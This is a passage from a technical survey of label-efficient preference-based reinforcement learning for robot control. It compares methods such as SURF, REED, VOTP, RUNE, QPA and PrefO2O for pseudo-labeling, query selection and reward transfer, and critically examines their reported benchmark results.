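The first term covers pairs with real labels and the second covers unlabeled pairs. $p$ is the predicted probability that the pseudo-label picks the better clip, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}(p > \tau)$ is 1 if $p$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ was 1, and the threshold was 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task. Each training batch contained four times as many unlabeled pairs as labeled ones because many unlabeled pairs do not pass the threshold.

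These thresholds are strict. A difference of 5 between the summed scores of two clips gives a probability of 0.993, which passes a threshold of 0.99 but not one of 0.999. Over 50-step clips, however, a difference of 5 averages only 0.1 per step, so a reward model can easily reach it once its scores clearly separate the two clips.

In SURF, the reward model benefits from labels it supplied itself partly because of temporal cropping. SURF cuts a shorter piece out of each clip in a pair and trains the model on the two pieces, keeping the original pair's label. For an unlabeled pair, the model predicts a label from the full clips and is then trained to reproduce it on the cropped ones. It therefore learns to make consistent predictions when a clip starts or ends slightly earlier or later.

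Cropping also creates more training pairs from each real label. The clips have 60 steps, and the program picks one length between 45 and 55 for both pieces and a separate starting point in each clip. One labeled pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, although they overlap heavily. Both pieces must have the same length because the model compares sums of per-step scores, so a longer piece could get a higher total just by having more steps. Cropping assumes that the teacher would give the same answer for the shorter pieces, which is doubtful if the gripper catches the handle only in the last five steps, since cropping may remove them.

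Park and colleagues added SURF to PEBBLE and tested the combination on simulated robots with a scripted teacher. With 400 labels on the window-opening task, SURF reached nearly 100% success, about the same as SAC with the true reward, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. SURF also matched SAC on three of the other five Meta-World tasks. On the walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. The improvement was largest with 50 or 100 labels.

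Park and colleagues also report that SURF needs about six times fewer labels than PEBBLE for the window, 400 compared with the 2,500 in PEBBLE's original paper. But the teacher compared pairs of 60-step clips for SURF and pairs of ten-step clips for PEBBLE, so it judged roughly 50,000 steps in both cases. Some of the sixfold saving may therefore come from longer clips, which also take a person longer to watch. The comparison at 400 labels is better evidence for SURF.

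### When confident predictions are wrong

The threshold filters out uncertain predictions, but confident predictions can still be wrong. Suppose the first few labels happen to favour clips with the arm high above the table. The reward model may then score a clip of a high arm that misses the drawer far higher than one of a low arm that grips it. The pair passes the threshold and receives the wrong pseudo-label, and training on that label widens the gap between the two scores. Similar pairs that were just below the threshold now pass it and receive wrong labels too. Researchers call this feedback loop *confirmation bias*.

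A real label can break the loop. If the scores differ by 6, a pseudo-label that agrees with the model barely changes the difference, because the slope of the loss is only about 0.0025. A real label that contradicts the model gives a slope of almost 1, about 400 times as large. However, someone has to compare that pair first, and programs that select pairs by disagreement among the reward models tend to skip it if all the models make the same confident mistake.

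*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which pseudo-labels did harm. Several offline methods were given ten labels from a scripted teacher. On a simulated hopper dataset, P-IQL, which used only these labels, scored 89 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. An offline version of SURF, which added pseudo-labels, scored 66. Luu and colleagues think inaccurate pseudo-labels and confirmation bias probably caused this. On four Meta-World tasks, however, SURF raised the average success rate from 31% to 51%. Offline learning may be especially vulnerable to inaccurate pseudo-labels because the robot never produces new clips that could expose them.

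### Checking the reward through the critic

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, use each label a second time. An ordinary reward model only has to explain the labels. Meta-Reward-Net also requires its rewards to produce a critic that explains them. To test the critic, it compares the critic's estimates for the first step of each clip:

$$P_Q(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(s_0^A, a_0^A) - Q(s_0^B, a_0^B))}}$$

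The difficulty is that this formula does not contain the reward model, so it does not directly show how to improve the rewards. Meta-Reward-Net makes the connection as follows:

1. It copies the critic and updates the copy once, using the current rewards.
2. It checks how well the updated copy predicts the labels.
3. It calculates how a small change in each reward would have changed the copy, and through it the prediction error.
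4. It adjusts the reward model in the direction that would have reduced the error, then trains the real critic and the policy on the new rewards.

This is called bilevel optimization because one learning problem (finding good rewards) contains another (training a critic on them). The reward model is also still trained on the labels with its ordinary loss.

With a scripted teacher and the same number of labels, Meta-Reward-Net learned better policies than PEBBLE and SURF on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks. The number of labels ranged from 100 for opening a window to 10,000 for hammering. On the walker and door tasks, the performance gap between the three methods narrowed as the number of labels rose from 100 to 2,000. Liu and colleagues compared the critics' value estimates with the true returns. On the door task, the mean squared error was 0.48 with Meta-Reward-Net and 0.52 with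 PEBBLE. On the walker task, it was 0.10 and 0.12, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The critic is an imperfect substitute for the teacher because it estimates the reward the current policy will earn from the clip's first step onwards, whereas the teacher judges what happened in the clip. If an arm starts next to the handle and then fumbles, the critic may correctly predict success from that starting point even though the teacher rightly dislikes the clip. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia et al., 2024) raises a related concern, that the policy could bias the reward meant to guide it.

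*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) continues the bilevel approach, again learning the reward at the outer level and the policy at the inner level. Its experiments keep much of PEBBLE's routine, with an exploration phase, new labels every 20,000 steps and a scripted teacher that answers 500 queries.

### Learning how the world responds

A reward model trained only on preference labels has to learn from them both what the robot's actions do and which results people prefer. Only the preferences require a person, so REED, a method by Metcalf and colleagues, learns what the actions do from every step the robot has taken.

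REED uses one network to turn the state and action into a vector $z_t$. A simple layer uses $z_t$ to predict a vector representing the next state, so $z_t$ has to capture the action's effect. The reward is a linear function of $z_t$. If pushing a drawer handle from two slightly different angles has the same result, both actions should get similar vectors, so a label about one will also affect the reward for the other. REED repeats this training before each round of queries.

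The researchers tried two training objectives. The *distillation* objective trains the network to predict a vector that points in the same direction as the actual one. The *contrastive* objective trains it to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates. On Meta-World, distillation often failed because consecutive states look alike, so the network could satisfy the objective by giving every state the same vector, which is useless for learning a reward. The contrastive objective avoids this because the network couldn't tell the candidates apart if their vectors were identical.

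To test whether REED's gains came merely from adding another training task, the researchers replaced its prediction task with one based on altered camera images. On the walker with 50 labels, this variant reached 5.6% of the performance achieved with the true reward and plain PEBBLE reached 5.5%, while REED did better than both.

### Starting from bad examples

Random motion is easy to collect and almost always bad, so Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train the reward model before collecting any preference labels. They record 50,000 steps of random behaviour, assign each step the lowest possible reward, such as 0, and train the reward model to predict that value.

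The same steps then go into the replay buffer, and the robot practises briefly before the first query. Otherwise, the teacher would use the first labels on flailing that the reward model already rates as bad. A few of the assigned rewards are wrong, because a randomly moving arm may occasionally nudge the drawer open.

Muslimani and Taylor added this pretraining to PEBBLE, SURF, Meta-Reward-Net and RUNE, a variant of PEBBLE that rewards the robot for exploring where the reward models disagree. They tested each method on nine simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. Pretraining significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. The versions without pretraining had access to the same random data, so the extra data alone does not explain the gains. Bad data from a related task also helped.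 For example, clumsy attempts at opening a drawer helped with opening a door about as much as random data from the door task did.

They also ran a study with 16 people, who compared two-second clips of simple simulated systems. Seven participants gave 40 labels per run for swinging up a pendulum, and twelve gave 48 for swinging up a pole on a cart, with three people doing both. On each task, pretraining beat plain PEBBLE in learning speed or final performance. Participants had written instructions on what to look for, such as preferring clips in which the pole swings higher, so their labels were probably more consistent than those of people who have to work out for themselves what good behaviour looks like.

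### Matching unlabeled clips to labeled ones

SURF gets its pseudo-labels from the reward model that they then help to train. VOTP, a method by Luu and colleagues, gets them from a separate video model and works offline, with recordings and a handful of labels. The video model, trained on videos of everyday human activities, turns each clip into a vector, and clips that show similar motion should have similar vectors.

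VOTP then matches unlabeled clips to labeled ones by optimal transport, a method for moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each of $N$ labeled clips is a source that holds $1/N$ of the material, and each of $M$ unlabeled clips is a destination that must receive $1/M$. The cost of moving material from clip $i$ to clip $a$ is the distance between their vectors. The solution is a table whose entries $\mu_{ia}$ show how strongly labeled clip $i$ matches unlabeled clip $a$. Because each labeled clip supplies exactly its share, no single labeled clip can be the only match for every unlabeled clip.

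Let $R_{ij}$ be 1 if the teacher preferred clip $i$ to clip $j$, −1 if the teacher preferred $j$, and 0 if there is no preference between them. The score for an unlabeled pair is

$$S(a,b) = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,\big(\mu_{ia}\mu_{jb} - \mu_{ib}\mu_{ja}\big)$$

A positive score means that $a$ resembles preferred clips and $b$ resembles rejected ones. Suppose the teacher has compared only two clips and preferred clip 1, where the robot opens the drawer, to clip 2, where it misses the handle. Clip 1 gives 0.4 of the material to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$, and clip 2 gives 0.1 to $a$ and 0.4 to $b$. The labeled pair counts once in each order, so the score is $2 \times (0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.30$. The highest possible score here is 0.5, so the normalized score is 0.6 in favour of $a$. VOTP keeps the pseudo-label if this score is above a threshold and then trains an ordinary reward model on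 the real and inferred labels together.

The main experiments used ten labels per task. The table below covers the simulated tasks labeled by a scripted teacher. Luu and colleagues used human labels for another hopper dataset, which the locomotion averages exclude. LiRE combines comparisons into ranked lists, and FTB generates improved trajectories with a diffusion model.

| Training data for the reward | Locomotion score, three D4RL datasets | Success, four Meta-World tasks |
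|---|---|---|
| Ten labels only (P-IQL) | 75.0 | 31.0% |
| SURF | 77.9 | 51.0% |
| FTB | 83.7 | 48.6% |
| LiRE | 95.8 | 64.0% |
| VOTP | 93.4 | 67.6% |
| Scripted labels for all pairs | 92.8 | 80.1% |
| True reward | 95.7 | 71.0% |

With ten labels, VOTP does much better than P-IQL or SURF, but its advantage over LiRE is small. LiRE is slightly ahead on these three locomotion datasets. VOTP's higher Meta-World average comes mostly from one task, sliding a plate, where it reached 58% and LiRE reached 38%. The two were almost equal on opening a drawer, at 71% for VOTP and 70% for LiRE.

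Optimal transport produced better policies than copying the label of the most similar labeled pair or averaging labels by similarity, using the same video model. VOTP also worked with new lighting, textures and moving backgrounds in the unlabeled clips. Average success on the door and drawer tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without these changes. The method still depends on which differences the video model's vectors capture. If a firm grip and a near miss have similar vectors, the inferred labels will be unreliable.

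### Comparisons at equal label budgets

Label savings from different papers are hard to compare because the tasks, clip lengths and settings differ. Metcalf and colleagues ran PEBBLE and four extensions of it on the same simulated tasks with the same number of labels from an error-free scripted teacher. They divided the true reward that each policy earned by what SAC earned with the true reward, and averaged this ratio over the whole of training. A value of 1 therefore means that a method kept pace with SAC, and fast learning counts as well as the final result. These are the averages over ten runs:

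| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
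| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

REED has the best average, but no method is best everywhere. Meta-Reward-Net is far ahead on the quadruped with 50 labels, where contrastive REED does worse than plain PEBBLE. SURF more than doubles PEBBLE's result on the walker with 50 labels but does much worse than PEBBLE on the cheetah with 500. Many of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs, which was typically 0.1 to 0.3.

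Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED can match earlier methods with a tenth of the labels, but their results support this only roughly, and only for locomotion. With 50 labels, contrastive REED reached 0.62 on the walker and 0.70 on the cheetah, while PEBBLE with 500 reached 0.74 and 0.86. On the quadruped, the distillation version of REED reached 0.65 with 50 labels, beating PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500, but that version fails on the Meta-World tasks. On the button-pressing task, no method with 2,500 labels came close to PEBBLE with 10,000.

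The savings also depend on clean labels. Metcalf and colleagues averaged results over four scripted teachers, including two that sometimes gave wrong answers and one that labeled close calls as ties. Contrastive REED still led (0.68), but SURF (0.54) and Meta-Reward-Net (0.50) scored about the same as plain PEBBLE (0.53).

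## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Pretraining, relabeling and pseudo-labels get more out of each answer. A program can also save labels by choosing which pairs of clips to compare, because randomly chosen pairs can waste them. If a reward model already assigns a 99% probability that a person will prefer a clip of the arm gripping the drawer handle to a clip of it waving in the air, the expected answer would barely change the scores. In other random pairs, the two clips are so alike that a person can only guess or call a tie.

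### Entropy and disagreement

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for PbRL, compared five rules for choosing pairs from the robot's stored experience:

- *Uniform sampling* picks pairs at random.
- *Entropy sampling* draws a larger random batch and keeps the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50:50. If $p$ is the predicted chance that a person prefers clip $A$, the entropy is $H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which peaks at 1 bit when $p = 0.5$.
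- *Disagreement sampling* trains several reward models and keeps the pairs for which their predictions vary most.
- *Coverage sampling* spreads the queries out, so that every pair in the batch resembles one that the teacher will see.
- *Hybrid sampling* filters by uncertainty and then spreads out the queries among the pairs that remain.

Entropy and disagreement can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose three reward models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to clip $A$ beating clip $B$, and all three assign 0.5 for another pair. The mean prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so its entropy is 1 bit for both, but the standard deviation across the models is 0.33 for the first pair and zero for the second.

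Only the first pair reveals uncertainty that more data could resolve. If the three models start out equally credible and the person picks $A$, Bayes' rule raises the credibility of the first model from 0.33 to 0.60 and lowers that of the third to 0.07. The same answer about the second pair leaves all three at 0.33. The models may agree on 0.5 for that pair because the two clips are equally good. But three networks can also agree on 0.5 because none has learned anything about such clips, in which case disagreement sampling will miss a useful question.

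Lee and colleagues tested the rules with PEBBLE on a simulated quadruped and several kinds of scripted teacher. Entropy and disagreement produced the best policies, while coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. With 2,000 queries and a teacher that labeled close pairs as ties, the two uncertainty rules picked more tied pairs than the others but still led to higher returns.

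### Bayesian queries for linear rewards

Before deep networks, researchers could directly calculate how much they would learn from an answer. Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 driving system scored a trajectory $A$ as $w \cdot \phi(A)$, a weighted sum of a few hand-designed features, and kept a probability distribution over the weights $w$. Each answer makes some weights less plausible. For example, if a person prefers the faster of two otherwise identical drives, weights that penalize speed become less probable.

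The system chose the pair that would rule out the most even if the person gave the less informative answer, a criterion called *volume removal*:

$$\max_{A,B}\; \min\Big( \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)\big] \Big)$$

A query can be scored by the share of the probability over possible reward functions that each answer is expected to remove. Calculating a new query after every answer keeps the person waiting, so Erdem Bıyık and Dorsa Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) selected several at once. The highest-scoring pairs of trajectories are often nearly identical, so one of the paper's remedies was to group the best candidates into clusters and ask about the most central pair in each.

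Volume removal has a flaw when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The minimum is largest when both answers are equally likely, and a clip paired with itself meets that condition perfectly. Later work by Bıyık and others used *information gain* instead:

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[P(A \succ B \mid w)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(A \succ B \mid w))\big]$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the weights were known. If we treat the three reward models above as three possible values of $w$, the pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$ bits, and the other pair scores $1 - 1 = 0$. A clip paired with itself also scores zero.

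This approach does not carry over directly to deep networks. A few hundred samples can represent the plausible values of a handful of weights, but a typical reward network has tens of thousands of weights or more. Deep methods therefore use a few separately trained networks as a crude substitute for the samples, and these networks are not guaranteed to cover the range of rewards that fit the labels. Useful queries are also harder to find, because they may require clips of behavior the robot cannot produce yet.

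Theoretical work continues on both problems. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that maintains probability distributions over the reward and over how the world responds to actions, and uses an approximation to keep the computation manageable. Schlaginhaufen (2025) proves performance guarantees for randomized exploration, which avoids the hard optimization that optimistic methods require, and extends the analysis to batches of queries.

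### Exploring where the reward models disagree

A selection rule can only pick from what the robot has already done. RUNE, by Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore uses disagreement to change the robot's behaviour as well. It pays the policy

$$r_t = \bar r(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\, \sigma(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

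where $\bar r$ is the mean prediction of three reward models, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ counts training steps. If the models score hovering at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and touching the handle at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, both have the same mean, but touching also earns a bonus.

Liang and colleagues set $\beta_0$ to 0.05 and limited the predicted rewards to between −1 and 1, which keeps the bonus small, at most about 0.06 per step. It mainly affects the choice between actions with similar predicted rewards. The bonus also shrinks over time, halving about every 7,000 steps with $\rho = 0.0001$, one of the three decay rates they tried.

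They added RUNE to PEBBLE on simulated Meta-World tasks with an error-free scripted teacher. These are the final success rates with the smaller of the two label budgets they tried for each task:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
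| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

RUNE also learned faster than three exploration bonuses that reward new or unpredictable states without regard to preferences. But each success rate averages only five runs, so some of the gaps are weaker evidence than they appear. PEBBLE's 80% on closing the door has a standard deviation of 40 points, as it would if four runs always succeeded and one always failed. In the later equal-budget comparison by Metcalf and colleagues, RUNE did no better on average than plain PEBBLE.

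### Questions the policy does not need answered

Uncertainty about the reward is only worth resolving if it affects what the robot does next. For example, the reward models may disagree most about old clips in which the arm strays under the table. If the current policy always reaches the handle but fails to pull it, labeling those clips improves the reward model without improving the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this mismatch explains why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random selection.

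In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Random selection and disagreement sampling both mostly picked segments from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing at random among recent segments led to much faster learning.

QPA draws queries from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. Half of the data for each policy update also comes from these trajectories, so that the critic learns most about the region the recent labels cover. QPA needs only one reward model. With a scripted teacher and equal numbers of labels, it outperformed PEBBLE and SURF on six simulated locomotion tasks and also did well on three Meta-World tasks. Part of the gain may come from cropping, since QPA cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labeled pair, but adding only QPA's selection rule to PEBBLE also improved PEBBLE's performance.

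Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer, in case the robot had done something good earlier, but performance fell. This is consistent with the B-Pref result, in which disagreement beat random selection on the quadruped, because both rules there drew on the full history. How recent the clips are may matter more than how uncertain the models are about them.

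However, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* that asking only about recent behaviour can make the reward model overfit to early feedback, after which the critic overestimates how well the robot will do. Their method, PoLiCER, selects clips by how likely the current policy would be to produce them, so it can still use an old clip that resembles what the robot does now. When the critic's outputs indicate a problem, PoLiCER resets the reward model and the critic that depends on it. Heo and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on locomotion and manipulation. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes sending the robot to rarely visited states close to its current behaviour and mixing familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries.

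Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the robot plan towards informative experience. Three groups of networks predict the reward, the next state and the long-term value. At each step, the planner imagines many action sequences and scores them by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big)$$

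Here $\mu^r$ and $\mu^q$ are the mean predictions of reward and value, and each $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the reward ($r$), the dynamics ($d$) or the value ($q$). UBP2 adjusts the $\lambda$ weights automatically during training. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. UBP2 favours query pairs with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Once the label budget runs out, an ordinary policy replaces the planner.

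The test used ten simulated Meta-World tasks and a scripted teacher. Success rates were averaged over all of training, so that fast learning counts too. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net. The same planner without uncertainty bonuses or special query selection reached 62.6%, so planning alone explains little of the improvement. On the drawer-opening task, UBP2 reached 77.7% and RUNE 35.9%.

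Removing one component at a time shows which kinds of uncertainty matter:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| Without value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its query selection | 69.3% |

Reward uncertainty, the only kind RUNE uses, contributed least to planning. UBP2's method of choosing queries mattered most. When Nabail and colleagues replaced that method with entropy sampling on the door-opening task, average success dropped to 0.1%, although entropy sampling had done well on the B-Pref quadruped. UBP2 ranks pairs from the entire replay buffer, which Hu and colleagues found harmful, but it probably avoids irrelevant old clips because it favors high predicted reward. Nabail and colleagues also prove that UBP2's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number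 of attempts. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, whereas the experiments use neural networks.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

An informative pair of clips is useless if the person cannot choose between them. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2026) showed five people clips of a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot next to a reference video with the desired body height and tilt. For each of 105 pairs, participants chose the clip closer to the reference or answered "can't decide". When the two clips were about equally far from the reference, participants answered "can't decide" for about 60% of the pairs. When the distances differed by more than 0.4 on the researchers' scale, participants always chose a clip. Each answer took about seven seconds on average.

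A single policy that improves in small steps tends to produce such undecidable pairs. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and compares its clips with those of earlier policies. A second network learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could judge a given pair. This prediction then becomes part of the reward:

$$r = (1-\beta)\, R^H + \beta\, R^D$$

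$R^H$ is the learned preference reward and $R^D$ is the predicted chance that people could judge the new policy against the older ones. With $\beta = 0.6$, ease of comparison counts for more than the preference reward. The network also influences which earlier policy appears in a query, but with the published coefficient of 0.001, the most decidable one is only about 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the least decidable.

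Kadokawa and colleagues measured efficiency with a simulated annotator that gave no preference when the gap was below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.4, DAPPER learned the target posture with the fewest queries. Without $R^D$, it needed more than three times as many, and methods that compared clips from a single policy did not learn the posture within 2,000 queries. The researchers also transferred the learned gaits to a real robot. The savings may be smaller with human annotators, because the simulated annotator was stricter than the human participants, who judged about 40% of even the closest pairs. Retraining from scratch also takes more computing time.

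Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, train three policies side by side. One of them, the anchor, maximizes only the learned reward. Each of the others maximizes

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is another network's estimate of the chance that policy $i$ produced state $s$. If the network cannot tell the three policies apart, the logarithm is about −1.1, and if it recognizes policy $i$ with certainty, it is 0. The extra term is therefore a penalty for behaving like the others. It applies only while a policy earns at least 90% of the anchor's learned reward, which stops the policies from becoming distinctive by being bad.

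With an error-free scripted teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well on simulated locomotion. When the teacher instead answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other, PB² scored about 750 on the walker, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Random answers are a harsh model of human uncertainty, though, since a person who can declare a tie does not have to guess.

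Driss and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary ensemble could provide the variety. They kept the three policies but replaced the penalty with a separate reward model for each, as a Bayesian method would give each policy a different plausible reward. On the locomotion tasks, this version did about as well as QPA, which uses a single reward model. This suggests that the separately trained networks had learned nearly the same reward.

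The results were less clear with very few labels. In a simple navigation task with six labels, where scores closer to zero are better, PB² averaged −141, the ensemble version −168 and QPA −285. With ten labels, QPA averaged −112, the ensemble version −116 and PB² −127. In a maze, PB² had the lowest score of the five methods with eight labels and the highest with twenty. Each average comes from five runs, and scores varied widely between them.

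## Reusing reward models across tasks

The methods described so far train a new reward model for every task, although many tasks have a lot in common. To open a door or a drawer, an arm has to reach the handle before it pulls. A reward model that has learned this from doors should need fewer labels for drawers.

### Training a model to adapt quickly

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain a reward network on comparisons from earlier tasks. They use MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for starting weights that a few training steps can turn into a good model for a new task. Let $\psi$ be the starting weights and $\mathcal{D}_i$ the labeled comparisons from earlier task $i$. An inner update adapts the weights to that task:

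$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. An outer update, with step size $\beta$, then improves the starting weights according to how well the adapted models do:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i', \mathcal{D}_i)$$

MAML can train a reward model on tasks with conflicting preferences, because it only requires the model to fit each task after the inner update. Ordinary pretraining tries to fit a single model to all the tasks at once. This is impossible if one task is to open a door and another is to close it, because the same two clips then get opposite labels.

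On a new task, the robot learns much as in PEBBLE, with queries chosen by ensemble disagreement. Whenever new labels arrive, the reward model is reset to its pretrained weights and adapted again to all labels collected so far. Continuing from the latest weights generally gave worse results.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten Meta-World tasks and tested on six others, with a scripted teacher in both phases. The new tasks required between 200 labels (closing a window or door) and 2,500 (Sweep Into). With that many labels, their method matched SAC trained on the true reward in every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE needed about twenty times as many labels to perform comparably.

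The twentyfold saving does not count the labels used for pretraining. The ten earlier tasks each had 25 variations, with 6,000 labels per variation, for a total of 1.5 million labels. At three to five seconds per label, a person would need between 1,250 and 2,100 hours to provide them. The method therefore makes most sense when the earlier tasks already have reward functions that can generate labels automatically.

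The new tasks needed few enough labels for people to provide them. In simulation, one user who knew the method and the benchmarks received 36 queries for moving a point to a target, 48 for a simple two-joint arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, including queries the user skipped. Pairs with high disagreement often looked identical, so half the queries in the window and door tasks were chosen at random. In a further test, four users each gave 48 labels for the two-joint arm, and the pretrained model beat PEBBLE for all of them. Its performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

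The experiments on a real Franka arm used no human labels. The policies learned in simulation from 200 scripted labels for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block, and then ran on the arm. For two reaching targets, the arm ended 6.1 and 5.6 cm away on average, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. For two pushing targets, the block ended 18.8 and 5.6 cm away, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. Pretraining helped, but the researchers had defined success as within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing, and all four averages exceed these limits.

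Pretraining can also hinder learning if the new task is unlike the old ones. With human labels, PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door because slamming the arm into it is enough. The pretrained reward model instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on tasks very different from the earlier ones.

Even with an adapted reward, the robot must still learn a policy by trial and error. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses preference queries to adapt the policy itself. Its method, ANOLE, selects queries expected to be informative and tolerates some wrong answers.

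### Transferring preferences without new labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed *PrefO2O* to work without any labels for the new task. They assume that people judge related tasks partly by the same qualities, such as whether the arm approaches the object directly. The method learns these qualities offline from human comparisons on a few source tasks.

The method trains three networks together. An encoder turns each clip into a vector $z$, with a separate input layer for each task so that robots with different joints and sensors can share the rest of the network. A reward model scores these vectors. The third network, a variational autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the difference $z_A - z_B$ between two clips' vectors. Training pushes the compressed vectors from different tasks towards the same mean and spread, while requiring them to predict which clip the person preferred.

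The robot then practises the new task, starting with the pretrained encoder and reward model, both of which continue to be trained. The autoencoder stays fixed and helps generate pseudo-labels. Like VOTP, PrefO2O uses optimal transport, but it matches pairs of clips across tasks. It looks for a matching that preserves distances, so that two similar source pairs correspond to two similar target pairs. The matched source pairs then vote on the label for each target pair.

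Each pseudo-label also gets a weight in the reward model's loss:

$$w = \max_y p(y) \cdot e^{-D/\bar D}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of the vote for label $y$, $D$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error for the target pair, and $\bar D$ is its average error on source pairs. If a label gets 80% of the vote and $D$ equals $\bar D$, the weight is $0.8 \times e^{-1}$, or about 0.29. A pair unlike anything in the source tasks is hard to reconstruct, so it gets a lower weight.

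A potential weakness of matching by distance is that swapping the two clips in every target pair reverses all the correct labels but leaves the distances between the uncompressed differences unchanged. Any information about which clip is better therefore has to be retained in the compressed vectors.

PrefO2O is "zero-shot" only in that nobody labels the target task. People with some experience of robot manipulation gave 100 labels for each source task, and most experiments used two or three source tasks. The robot still needs ordinary reinforcement learning on the target task.

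In simulated manipulation and walking, PrefO2O learned better policies than both PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, and a method that uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model to answer the queries. Wang and colleagues also report that PrefO2O matched or exceeded SAC with the true reward and a PbRL baseline trained on the target task. A scripted teacher supplied the labels for the PbRL baseline, although the abstract describes the labels for such baselines as real human feedback. Performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the source and target tasks used different robots.

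Hejna and Sadigh's method did poorly in this comparison, even with 100 human labels for the target task. However, it had only about 300 labels for pretraining, compared with 1.5 million in its original Meta-World experiments. The result shows that MAML needs a lot of pretraining data, but it is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare if both had that data.

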